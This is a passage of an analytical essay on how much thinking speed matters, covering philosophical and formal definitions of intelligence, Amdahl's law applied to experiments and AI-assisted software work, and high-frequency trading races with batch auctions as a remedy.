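| Build up from shorter routes | about 660 years | under 6 hours |

A slow mind that uses the better method finishes about 15 million times sooner than a mind a million times faster that checks every route, though it has to store about 840 million entries. If both minds check every route, the faster one can handle only four more cities in the same time.

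So quality of thought can matter far more than speed, at least on problems whose step counts grow this steeply. The example doesn't refute Egan, who never said how much patience the notebook would take, but it does show that "given enough patience" can mean more patience than anyone could have. One commenter under the *Interview with Greg Egan* made the same point about people, saying that being able to follow the physicist Edward Witten's thoughts given unlimited time is of little use to someone with limited time.

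### Dennett's case for speed

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took nearly the opposite view in "Fast Thinking", a chapter of his book *The Intentional Stance*. He wrote that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. In his view, a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to look after itself is not intelligent in practice, however complex its thoughts are.

Dennett was replying to Searle, who used the Chinese Room to argue that running the right program is not enough to produce a mind. Dennett thought it was enough, as long as the program ran fast enough to deal with the world. To show why hardware still matters, he considered a brain in a flat, two-dimensional world. Its wires couldn't pass over one another, but signals could take turns at the crossings, like cars at traffic lights. The flat brain could compute anything a three-dimensional one could, but the waiting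 would make it slower, perhaps too slow to control a body.

Dennett then asked the reader to compare two machines running the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. The slow one might be made of beer cans and string. Both compute the same function, so in one sense they have the same abilities, but only the fast machine can guide a body through the real world. If the fast machine takes half a second to decide to step out of the way of a bicycle, the slow one takes almost six days. Dennett said one might therefore call the fast machine "literally a mind" but refuse to call the slow one a mind.

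But he thought that what matters is speed relative to the environment, not some critical speed at which a mind appears. In a universe where everything important happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligent creature could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. If it then came to our universe, it would be helpless. Slowing down the outside world would help the machine made of beer cans as much as speeding up the machine would.

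Dennett also suspected that no digital computer would ever run the right program fast enough to match a human in real time. He was willing to bet a considerable sum that anything as quick-witted in dealing with the world as C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, would turn out to have an organic brain. This was partly because Sejnowski had estimated that the brain was five orders of magnitude faster than the parallel computers of the time. That reason is now out of date, since a single H100 chip matches Sejnowski's estimate of the brain's speed. Dennett also speculated that neurons might compute with their internal molecules, which would make them much harder to imitate, but the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told him that the results would spread through the cell too slowly to be useful. Dennett called this line of argument "inconclusive at best".

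Dennett's main point doesn't depend on the forecast. It is also compatible with most of what Egan said, because Egan made an exception for responding to events in real time. Egan was interested in what a mind can understand, and Dennett in what it takes to steer a body. They could agree on the facts and still disagree about which ability should be called intelligence.

If speed is part of intelligence, then how intelligent people are can depend on how fast their rivals are. A faster opponent is part of a slow mind's environment, so its arrival has much the same effect as speeding up the world. People would then become less intelligent in Dennett's practical sense whenever a faster competitor appeared, even though nothing in their heads had changed. That seems wrong as a description of the people, though it could easily be right as a prediction of how well they would do.

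### Tests with and without a clock

Researchers who try to define intelligence mathematically have to decide what to do about time. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter left it out. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

In this formula, π is the agent and μ is an environment, which might be a game, a maze or a puzzle. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. The sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total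 reward can't exceed 1.

Time doesn't affect the score because the agent and the environment take turns, and the environment waits for the agent to move, however long that takes. The theoretical agent with the highest possible score, AIXI, is not computable, so no machine could work out its moves exactly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) points out that two agents that act identically receive the same score, even if one would need so much computing that it never got to act.

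Legg and Hutter deliberately left time out of their definition of intelligence. Some other definitions they quote include it, such as that of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who describes intelligence as making the best use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter consider such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited computing is an unavoidable part of reality, they argue, the definition doesn't need to mention it. If it isn't, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they used so many resources. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human for doing so with a smaller brain.

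The rat example is a good argument about brain size, but it applies less clearly to time. If two students solve the same problems and one takes a tenth as long, many people would call the quicker one more intelligent. The claim that time limits are superfluous also fits the verbal definition better than the formula. A slow agent in the real world fails to reach many of its goals, so its slowness counts against it without any special rule, but slowness never counts in the formula because the environment always waits for the agent to act.

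Schaul and colleagues wanted a practical test, so they had to account for time again. They considered two ways to do this. One lets the agent take as long as it likes but adjusts its score for the time it uses. They rejected this because "hyperactive" agents could exploit it. Suppose a careful agent makes one move a minute and earns 0.9 points for it, while another agent makes 1,000 random moves a minute and earns 0.01 points for each. The random agent wins by 10 points a minute to 0.9.

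The other way, which they preferred, gives every agent a fixed amount of time and measures how well it does. The agent may spend some of that time practising, and its score is its average reward over the games it completes afterwards, so playing many bad games doesn't help. Ideally, the game continues while the agent thinks, and the agent passes until it has decided. This penalises slow thinking more in some games than in others, much as Dennett's argument would suggest.

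But they would rather measure the budget in something like processor instructions than in seconds, so that the result doesn't depend on the hardware. If the game's clock also counts instructions, a program gets the same score on a chip ten times faster, but may well score higher if it is rewritten to need a tenth as many instructions. The test would give Dennett's two machines identical scores, because it measures how efficiently an agent thinks, which isn't quite the same as how fast it thinks.

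In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a test that takes physical time into account. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as intended to suit anything from a robot to an extraterrestrial. The examiner can stop this "anytime" test at any moment and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. One simple way to include time is to give the agent a fixed number of seconds in each environment. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) explains that more physical time generally allows an agent more observations. For instance, the agent could move around at random very quickly at first, then use what it had learned for the rest of the test. A faster agent would gain similarly, because it could fit more actions into the same period.

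Even so, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe did not want speed to decide the result. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) requires the test to adapt to the time scale of the system being tested, so that it works for very slow systems as well as very fast ones. If it adapted perfectly, a slow mind would get enough time to show what it could do. This makes sense for measuring intelligence across different kinds of beings, but a real rival has no reason to give a slower opponent more time.

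In a later paper, *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter considers a society of intelligent agents living in a virtual world on ever faster computers. He concludes that a speed explosion, as measured from outside, would be inevitable, but an intelligence explosion would not. If all the agents and their world sped up equally, no agent would gain an advantage over another. Hutter does expect free agents in such a world to compete for computing resources, and he thinks evolutionary pressure should then make them more intelligent. In that case, the added intelligence would come from the competition, and faster computers would only make it happen sooner as measured from outside.

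### Quick people and high scores

Psychologists have looked for a link between speed and intelligence in people since the nineteenth century. Francis Galton believed that reaction time was a rough indicator of intelligence. In 1884 he opened a laboratory in London where he tested visitors' height, eyesight and reactions, and he eventually collected data on about 17,000 of them. Smithsonian Magazine's *Does Thinking Fast Mean You're Thinking Smarter?* reports that many recent tests have found no consistent relationship, while some have found a weak but clear tendency for people with shorter reaction times to score higher on intelligence tests. Sheppard and Vernon's 2008 review of fifty years of research on mental speed also found that quicker people tend to score higher, though the link was modest.

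If speed and test scores had a modest correlation of 0.3, differences in speed would account for only 9 percent of the variation in scores (0.3² = 0.09). Reaction time would then be a poor guide to any one person's score, even though the average scores of quick and slow groups could still differ.

Michael Woodley and his colleagues drew a much larger conclusion from the link between reaction time and intelligence. They argued that people have slowed down since Victorian times, and used reaction times from 14 studies conducted between the 1880s and 2004 to calculate a loss of 1.16 IQ points a decade, or about 13 points in all. Critics told Smithsonian Magazine that such old and varied data can't support this conclusion, because reaction times depend on how much a study emphasises accuracy, whether people practise first and what kind of signal they respond to. The critics have a strong case,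 since a difference in procedure that shifts reaction times by a few milliseconds could be mistaken for a change in the human mind.

Using these studies to decide whether speed is part of intelligence also has more general problems. Someone who is healthy, alert and motivated may do better on both kinds of test without either ability causing the other. Many intelligence tests also have time limits, so speed can raise the score directly. A student who thought 100 times as fast would have the equivalent of 25 days for a six-hour mathematics exam, which would help a lot with problems they could eventually solve but not with those they could never solve. And the differences in speed between healthy people are tiny compared with the ratios in Bostrom's or Vinge's examples, so even from a perfect correlation among humans we could infer little about a mind that ran a thousand times faster.

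Schirner and colleagues (2023) found that people with higher intelligence scores actually took longer to solve hard problems. This may look like evidence against any link between speed and intelligence, but how long someone takes depends on two things:

time to answer = number of steps × time per step

A person who checks more possibilities before answering can take longer than someone who settles for the first plausible answer, even if the first person takes each step faster. People can also answer sooner by accepting more mistakes. So researchers can't tell how fast someone thinks from how long that person takes on a hard problem. They would need to compare people who went through the same steps, and they have no reliable way of knowing whether two people did.

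## The view that the outside world sets the pace

Most projects involve more than thinking. A biologist who has planned an experiment still has to wait for the cells to grow, and an architect with a finished design has to wait for the builders. If such waits take up most of the time in any project that matters, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person will finish only a little sooner.

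Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argued for this view in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. Thinkism is his name for the belief that thinking cleverly enough about a problem is all it takes to solve it. He criticizes a forecast in which a smarter-than-human AI works out how proteins fold within hours, emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building better machines. Kelly expects "not much" to happen the day after such an AI appears.

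Kelly argues that nobody knows exactly how cells age, and that no mind could work it out just by reading the existing papers. Finding out will take many experiments on living things, and those experiments last days, months or years. Similarly, he argues, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He expects people to simulate whole cells one day and run the simulations very fast, but they would have to check the results against real cells, which live at their usual pace.

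One step in the forecast has since gone better than Kelly's argument would suggest. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins so well that it has replaced a lot of slow laboratory work and won its creators a Nobel Prize. But it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades determining.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes the limits in more detail in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and asks what would still hold it back. Cells, animals, hardware and people all move at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, which has many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even a far better mind could predict them only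 slightly further ahead. Human laws and habits also slow progress, and no intelligence can break the laws of physics.

Yet Amodei is much more optimistic than Kelly. He guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He says much of the progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, and that many of those discoveries could have come sooner. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, for example, was delayed mostly because nobody had thought of it. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

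Amodei is also open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. These views are consistent if each discovery has a minimum delay but many can proceed at once, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same rate as 100 in one. Suppose a discovery takes three experiments in a row, each lasting six months. Nobody could make that discovery within a year, however many laboratories they had, but with enough laboratories they could make thousands of such discoveries in ten years.

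### Delays after the invention works

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a technology changes the world only as people put it to use. Somebody has to turn an AI model into a product, users have to learn how to work with it, and organisations and laws may have to change. A follow-up guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous costs. They say an AI can't remove such obstacles by improving its own design, because the obstacles lie outside it.

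Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* also use the example of factory electrification. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan argues that AI systems will often also have to learn inside real organisations. For example, a travel-booking agent has to encounter real failures to learn from them, and customers may be reluctant to let it practise on their bookings. He accepts that convincing simulations, or skills that carried over from games to more open-ended work, would count against his view.

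### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. His argument was about computers with many processors, but the formula now called Amdahl's law applies to any job with a part that speeds up and a part that doesn't:

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that goes on the part that speeds up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes. Take a project that needs 60 days of thinking and 40 days of experiments, so that p is 0.6. A mind with a speed ratio of 10 gets:

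S = 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.06) ≈ 2.17

It finishes in 46 days.

| Speed ratio | Thinking | Experiments | Whole project | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 days | 40 days | 100 days | 1 |
| 2 | 30 days | 40 days | 70 days | 1.43 |
| 10 | 6 days | 40 days | 46 days | 2.17 |
| 100 | 14 hours | 40 days | 40.6 days | 2.46 |
| Unlimited | none | 40 days | 40 days | 2.5 |

Doubling the speed of thought saves 30 days, while going from a ratio of 10 to unlimited speed saves only 6 more. If the project had needed 5 days of thinking and 95 of experiments, even unlimited speed would have saved just 5 days. This is the core of Kelly's argument, and the arithmetic is correct.

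However, p is often hard to determine, because much waiting is for other people to think. If one employee starts thinking ten times faster, the days a colleague spends considering a proposal still count as waiting, but they count as thinking if the colleague speeds up too.

### Why the faster side can still win by weeks

It is tempting to conclude that speed can't matter much in a contest if it can't make a project more than 2.5 times faster. But that doesn't follow. Suppose two companies start the 100-day project on the same morning, and whoever finishes first gets the only contract. One thinks at human speed and the other ten times faster. Both have to wait 40 days for their experiments, so the wait gives neither of them an advantage. The faster company finishes on day 46 and the slower one on day 100:

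lead = thinking time × (1 − 1 ÷ speed ratio) = 60 × 0.9 = 54 days

The length of the experiments doesn't affect the lead. If they took four years, the faster company would still finish 54 days ahead. Even if the project needed only one day of thinking, the faster company would finish almost 22 hours ahead, which could be enough when credit goes to the scientist who publishes first.

Experiments can take more or less time than expected, so luck can matter more than a small lead. Suppose each company's experiments take 40 days on average, with a standard deviation of 10 days, and that delays at one company don't affect the other. If the durations follow a bell curve, a company with a 54-day lead wins more than 99.9 percent of the time. If the project needs one day of thinking instead of 60, the faster company wins only about 53 percent of the time. Luck also matters when both companies are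 already fast. In the original project, a company with a ratio of 100 finishes its thinking just 5.4 days before a company with a ratio of 10, and wins about 65 percent of the time.

The limit also matters if the slower company starts early. If luck plays no part, a company with a head start of more than 60 days can't lose to any rival that still has to do 40 days of experiments.

The lead keeps growing over a long series of projects. After five projects, the company with a ratio of 10 has taken 230 days and the slower one 500. If each project improves the tools for the next, the faster company's technology advances about 2.2 times as fast as its rival's, not 10 times. This compounding is much weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares need for a small lead to grow very quickly, but it could easily decide a contest between two companies.

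Narayanan's own remarks on business fit this distinction. He told Cotra that running a successful company is about having an edge over others trying to do the same. AI could take decades to change the economy and still put one company ahead of another in the meantime.

### Using the wait

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* (2012), Gwern asks what people could do with a chamber from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*, in which a year passes for every day outside. He finds surprisingly few uses for it. Because the door opens only once a day, the people inside spend that year unable to send or receive messages, order a missing part or ask an expert, and they come out a year older. Google could lock its Android programmers inside and get a year's worth of bug fixes the next day, but someone would still have to test the fixes in the real world, review them and send them to customers.

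The exceptions Gwern finds are mostly races. A hedge fund might pay a few million dollars to send in its analysts with a copy of the data they need, because a year's head start could let the fund beat its competitors.

Gwern then argues that a brain emulation would be much better off than a mind stuck in the chamber, which people tend to picture when they dismiss the value of fast thinking. It could use the internet, even if every page seemed to take minutes to load. It could draw on the outside world's power stations and factories, and it wouldn't age. While it waited for an experiment, it could work on something else or slow itself down.

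A fast mind can avoid spending most of its time idle by working on something else while an experiment runs, but this doesn't make the experiment finish sooner. If the mind experiences 365 days for each day outside, a 40-day experiment lasts 40 subjective years. The mind could do a great deal in that time, but if a contest depends on the experiment's result, the mind still has to wait the 40 days.

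### Making the wait shorter

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the time experiments take limits the gains from faster thinking. They imagine a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse would cut the trip to an hour and 12 minutes, but no vehicle could make it shorter than the hour spent in the shop. However, they argue that extra thinking can also shorten the experiments.

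Sometimes a mind can find an answer by thinking harder about what it already knows. For example, AI systems have learned to control robots, in some cases entirely in simulation. By Narayanan's own standard, this is some evidence against his view, though programmers can simulate a robot's joints much more accurately than a living cell.

A fast mind could also replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. If a quick test gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, the majority of 25 such tests is right about 98 percent of the time. This works only if the tests make different mistakes. If a drug affects mouse cells differently from human cells, repeating the test on more mouse cells gives the same wrong answer.

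Running experiments in parallel can save even more time. Suppose the 40 days consist of eight five-day experiments, each with two possible results, and each result determines which experiment comes next. Instead of waiting for each result, a company could run every experiment it might need at the same time. That would take 255 experiments instead of 8, but they would be finished in five days. Running two stages at a time would take only 12 experiments and 20 days. With ten possible results at each stage, though, running everything at once would take more than 11 million experiments.

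The slower company can pay for parallel experiments too. If both companies cut the wait to five days and the extra planning takes no time, the slower company finishes in 65 days and the company with a ratio of 10 finishes in 11 days. The lead is still 54 days, but the faster company is now almost six times as fast instead of about twice as fast. So anything that shortens experiments for everyone makes thinking speed matter more.

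Yudkowsky and Soares offer the Human Genome Project as an example of people working around delays. It was due to take 15 years but took 13, after better methods and equipment let researchers map most of the genome in the last two years. Work can go quickly once someone finds a better method, but the project as a whole was only about 1.15 times faster than planned.

Their other main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. They say that testing the theory on new data took eight years, until astronomers measured how much the sun bent starlight during the eclipse of 1919, but that the wait didn't delay any real progress. The theory already explained a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't, so a careful thinker could have accepted it sooner.

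But Einstein didn't finish the theory until 1915. The eight years only work if counted from 1911, when he predicted that the sun would bend light by half the amount he later calculated. He corrected the mistake without seeing a successful eclipse measurement, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. Still, anyone who had trusted the 1911 figure without testing it would have been wrong by a factor of two. And the data on Mercury existed only because astronomers had watched the planet for a long time.

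### Trials, buildings and consent

Clinical trials are harder to speed up. A trial of 10,000 patients that lasts a month can't show what a drug does after five years. Amodei points out that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. If a drug's effect is twice as large, a trial typically needs only about a quarter as many patients. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months, though Amodei thinks approval arguably should have taken about two.

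A mind that designs better drugs can get them through trials sooner. This depends on the quality of its thought as much as on its speed, and it doesn't help with effects that take years to appear. For drugs against ageing, Amodei hopes for reliable early signs in the body of whether a treatment is working. But researchers would first have to establish that those signs predict how long people live, which would itself take a long time.

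Construction has similar limits. A fast mind might find a design with fewer parts or have workers make several sections at once. But engineers usually judge the strength of concrete after it has hardened for 28 days, which would feel like about 77 years to a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human one. Amodei similarly argues that a superintelligence might do little better than people at physics until someone had built a bigger accelerator, though it might speed up the construction.

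Other people's right to say no causes a different kind of delay. Patients have to volunteer for a trial, and a town may want to hold hearings before anyone builds a factory there. A fast mind can answer every objection within seconds, but it can't make people decide any sooner. These limits hold only for those who respect them. A criminal with a fast mind could skip ethics review, but would still have to wait for cells to grow. Cotra argues that regulation and people's preferences won't hold back illegitimate and harmful uses of AI the way they hold back helpful ones.

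### More code, not much more software

Programming is a good place to look for these delays, because AI already writes a lot of code while people still do much of the other work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. It compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table gives the estimated combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

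| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The developers produced over 17 times as much code but only 30 percent more releases. A release can contain one small fix or months of work, so the count could miss growth in their size. But figures from four app marketplaces show a similar gap. The number of new apps grew, while total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Demirer and colleagues couldn't tell whether many of the extra apps weren't very good or people needed more time to find them.

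They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, more code is useless without more human effort to go with it. They estimate the elasticity at 0.25, which is low. In a simple version of such a model, with equal weights and human effort fixed at 1:

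output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26 percent. Amdahl's law has the same form with exponents of −1, and with equal weights it would allow output to double at most. The equal weights are only an illustration, but they show how a very large gain at one stage can become a small gain at the next.

Because the comparison is not randomised, developers who take up AI tools may differ from others in ways that matching misses. The comparison also leaves out software that companies build for their own use. Demirer and colleagues add that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI, so the numbers may not apply to other work.

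*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose managers had told developers to double their output with AI. After the order, changes written by AI took about 20 percent longer than others to get from their first human review to acceptance, even after accounting for their size. The company kept up mostly by letting more changes skip human review. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

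Unlike Kelly's delay, which comes from cells growing at their own pace, a reviewer's delay is mostly thinking, and a company can give that thinking to a faster mind. Gwern predicted in 2012 that companies would have a growing incentive to do so. As the machines get faster, the human part takes up nearly all the remaining time, so a company that removes it gains a large advantage over its competitors.

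Some companies have gone further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other developers insist that people must stay responsible for every change. In the company that doubled its target, the number of changes that developers later reversed grew 1.4 times, while the total number of changes grew 1.8 times. That is mildly reassuring about quality, although developers reverse only the mistakes they notice.

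Even after AI researchers finish their code, they have to wait for computers to train and test new models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its 2026 report on tests of the model, finds no sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress due to AI, although Claude writes most of the company's code. By Amdahl's law, making one activity instantaneous can double the pace only if that activity used to take at least half the time. If writing code took 40 percent of the time, doing it instantly would make the work only about 1.7 times faster. A company with such tools would still finish a 100-day project 40 days before a rival without them.

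## Trading, and the view that the rules decide what speed is worth

Most stock exchanges handle orders one at a time. When several traders want the same shares at the same price, the first order to arrive gets them, however small its lead. Some firms therefore spend heavily to be a few millionths of a second ahead.

Their business is high-frequency trading, in which computers send and cancel large numbers of orders with very short response times. Many of these firms act as market makers. A market maker offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, so investors can trade without waiting for each other. The difference between the two prices, called the spread, is the maker's income. The maker's risk is that news arrives while its offers are still open.

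### One stale price and ten fast firms

Suppose a share is worth £10.00 and a market maker offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.01 and to buy 1,000 at £9.99. Then public news raises the value to £10.05. The offer to sell at £10.01 is now stale, and anyone who accepts it gains 4p a share, or £40. The maker sends a message to cancel the offer at the same moment as nine equally fast rivals send orders to buy.

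All ten messages reach the exchange together, but it processes them one at a time. If the order is random, the maker has one chance in ten of cancelling in time. Its expected loss is £36, and each rival's expected gain is £4. The rivals can expect to profit from the news even though all ten traders have the same information and are equally fast.

The maker has to recover this loss from investors. Suppose two investors, each trading 1,000 shares, come along for every piece of news like this one. At 1p a share they pay the maker £20 in all, which leaves it £16 short. So it must move its prices further from £10.00. Breaking even isn't enough either, because the maker could stop offering prices and join the rivals. It will stay only if making the market pays as well as racing. If h is the maker's charge in pence per share, and the news moves the value by 5p, this happens when:

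2 × h = 5 − h, so h ≈ 1.67 pence

Investors now pay £33.33 for each piece of news, and the stale offer is worth £33.33 to whoever catches it. The maker loses that sum nine times in ten, which costs it £30 on average and leaves it £3.33. Each rival wins the sum one time in ten, so it also makes £3.33 on average. A slow maker charging the same price would lose every race and earn nothing. Being as fast as the others is therefore worth £3.33 to each of the ten firms, and investors pay all of it, including those who would have been happy to wait a second to trade.

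If one firm became slightly faster than the other nine, it could win every race and collect the whole £33.33. That gives each firm a reason to buy faster equipment. But if all ten buy it, each firm's chance of winning returns to one in ten, and the only change is that they have all paid for the equipment. Only a firm's speed relative to the others matters here, whether they all trade in milliseconds or microseconds.

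### Shorter gaps, the same profit

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, looked for this pattern in two products that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One is a futures contract that trades in Chicago, and the other is a fund that trades in and around New York. Their prices move almost together over a minute but hardly seem related over a thousandth of a second, because one moves first and the other follows a moment later. Until the second price catches up, a trader can buy the cheaper product, sell the more expensive one and keep the difference.

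Between 2005 and 2011, the median life of these gaps fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, while the typical profit per gap stayed about the same. Competition only raised the speed a firm needed to make a profit, whereas in most businesses it shrinks the profit itself. A trader who took 50 milliseconds to respond would have been quick enough for most gaps in 2005 but for very few in 2011. The firm Spread Networks spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, which cut the time for a message and reply from 16 milliseconds to 13.

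Budish and colleagues estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year. The same race takes place wherever two prices should move together, so there are very many such trades, and their total value can't be calculated from this estimate.

### A race a minute in London

Races are hard to count because an exchange's public record shows only orders that succeed. If five firms go after a stale price and one gets it, the record shows only that firm's trade. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, instead obtained every message that traders and the London Stock Exchange sent each other over nine weeks in 2015. The 2.2 billion messages include replies telling traders that an order or cancellation had come too late. They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price at practically the same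 time, and some succeeded while others failed.

| London races, 2015 | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in each FTSE 100 share | 537, about one a minute |
| Most common gap between the winner and the first loser | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume | about 22% |
| Average value of a race | about £2 |
| Races won by the top three firms | about 55% |
| Races won by the top six firms | 82% |

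A microsecond is a millionth of a second, so the usual winning margin is about 20,000 times shorter than a simple human reaction. In about 4 percent of races, the winning message arrived after the first losing one but overtook it because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

The top three firms also accounted for about 66 percent of the losses. So the fastest firms have at most an edge over each other, though their advantage over everyone else looks much closer to decisive. The top six took about 80 percent of the shares that changed hands in races but had posted only 42 percent of the offers. A good deal of the money therefore went from slower firms to faster ones that took their offers before they could withdraw them.

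In about a fifth of races, the winner had lost money one second later. The average gain is small, but together the gains amount to 0.53 hundredths of a percent of all trading outside races, or about 53p on a trade of £10,000. Investors in these shares paid an average spread of a little over 3 hundredths of a percent, and Aquilina and colleagues calculate that trading would cost 17 percent less without the races. They estimate that the races are worth about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. The worldwide figure assumes that other exchanges resemble London's, and it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race.

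An ordinary saver need not worry about 53p, but a pension fund that trades billions might. For the question of whether speed wins, it matters more that these races involve so little thinking. Aquilina and colleagues define them as contests over opportunities so mechanical and obvious that speed is nearly all that matters. The races are good evidence that acting first can be worth billions, but they don't show how much speed would help a mind with a difficult problem to work out.

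### What changes when orders wait for each other

Budish and colleagues argue that speed earns this money because exchanges treat time as continuous and process orders one by one. Both practices come from the trading floor, where people shouted or signalled to each other and whoever seemed to be first counted as first. Computers can apply the same rule to time differences too small for a person to notice, which lets traders profit from an advantage that helps nobody else.

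Their alternative is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a fixed interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, without ranking them by arrival time. At the end of each interval, it finds the price at which supply equals demand, and all trades happen at that price.

If the news in the earlier example comes 40 milliseconds into a 100-millisecond interval, the maker has 60 milliseconds to withdraw its stale offer, which is plenty for a computer. Even if it fails to, the nine rivals can't win by being first, because each has to outbid the others. They all know the share is worth £10.05, so their bids push the price to about that, and the maker loses little.

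A small advantage in speed matters only when the news comes so late in the interval that the faster trader can still act and the slower one can't. If one trader is 0.1 milliseconds faster than another, that window lasts 0.1 milliseconds. With news equally likely at any moment:

chance that the edge matters = edge ÷ interval = 0.1 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000

At London's rate of 537 races a day, such an edge would matter in each share about once every two days. Even then, two traders who both made the deadline would have to compete on price.

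| Faster trader's edge | 10-millisecond batch | 100-millisecond batch | One-second batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 milliseconds | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 millisecond | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 milliseconds | every time | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 seconds | every time | every time | every time |

The last row shows the limit of batching. It makes firms equal when their speeds are already close, but a person who needs ten seconds longer than a computer to respond to news will miss a hundred auctions in a row. Reducing that person's disadvantage to one in a thousand would take an interval of 10,000 seconds, almost three hours. The right rules could therefore remove most of the value of a microsecond, but to do the same for a speed ratio of 1,000, they would have to slow the market to the pace of its slowest member, and other users would have good reason to object.

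Batch auctions remove the reward for acting first, but a trader still profits from analysing a company better or from using the interval to think harder about what the news means.

### Why most exchanges still work one order at a time

Some opponents of batching point to the cost of changing. Brokers and exchanges have built their software around continuous trading, and regulators have written many rules around it. Coordination is also a problem, because American shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues. If only one switched, its customers would wait for an auction while prices moved everywhere else. Even a tenth of a second's wait would leave a trader who needs to complete two linked trades unsure of the second price while committing to the first.

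A more serious objection is that fast traders are useful. They provide many of the offers that investors trade against, and investors might pay more if these traders left. Aquilina and colleagues accept that trading became much cheaper as computers replaced people, but they note that most of the fall in cost came by the mid-2000s, before the race reached microseconds. Batching would also let computers keep making markets. It would remove only the profit from catching stale offers, and market makers currently have to charge investors to cover their losses from it. This reply seems right as far as it goes, but the 17 percent saving is a calculation that nobody has tested by switching the London market to batches.

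Few exchanges have adopted batching despite the arguments for it, which may be partly because those who could change the rules profit from them. According to a summary by the investment firm a16z crypto of a talk by Budish, modern stock exchanges make their money from selling data and speed, not from trading fees. An exchange that made speed worthless would lose some of this income. Aquilina and colleagues add that the few firms that win most of the races have a strong incentive to keep things as they are.

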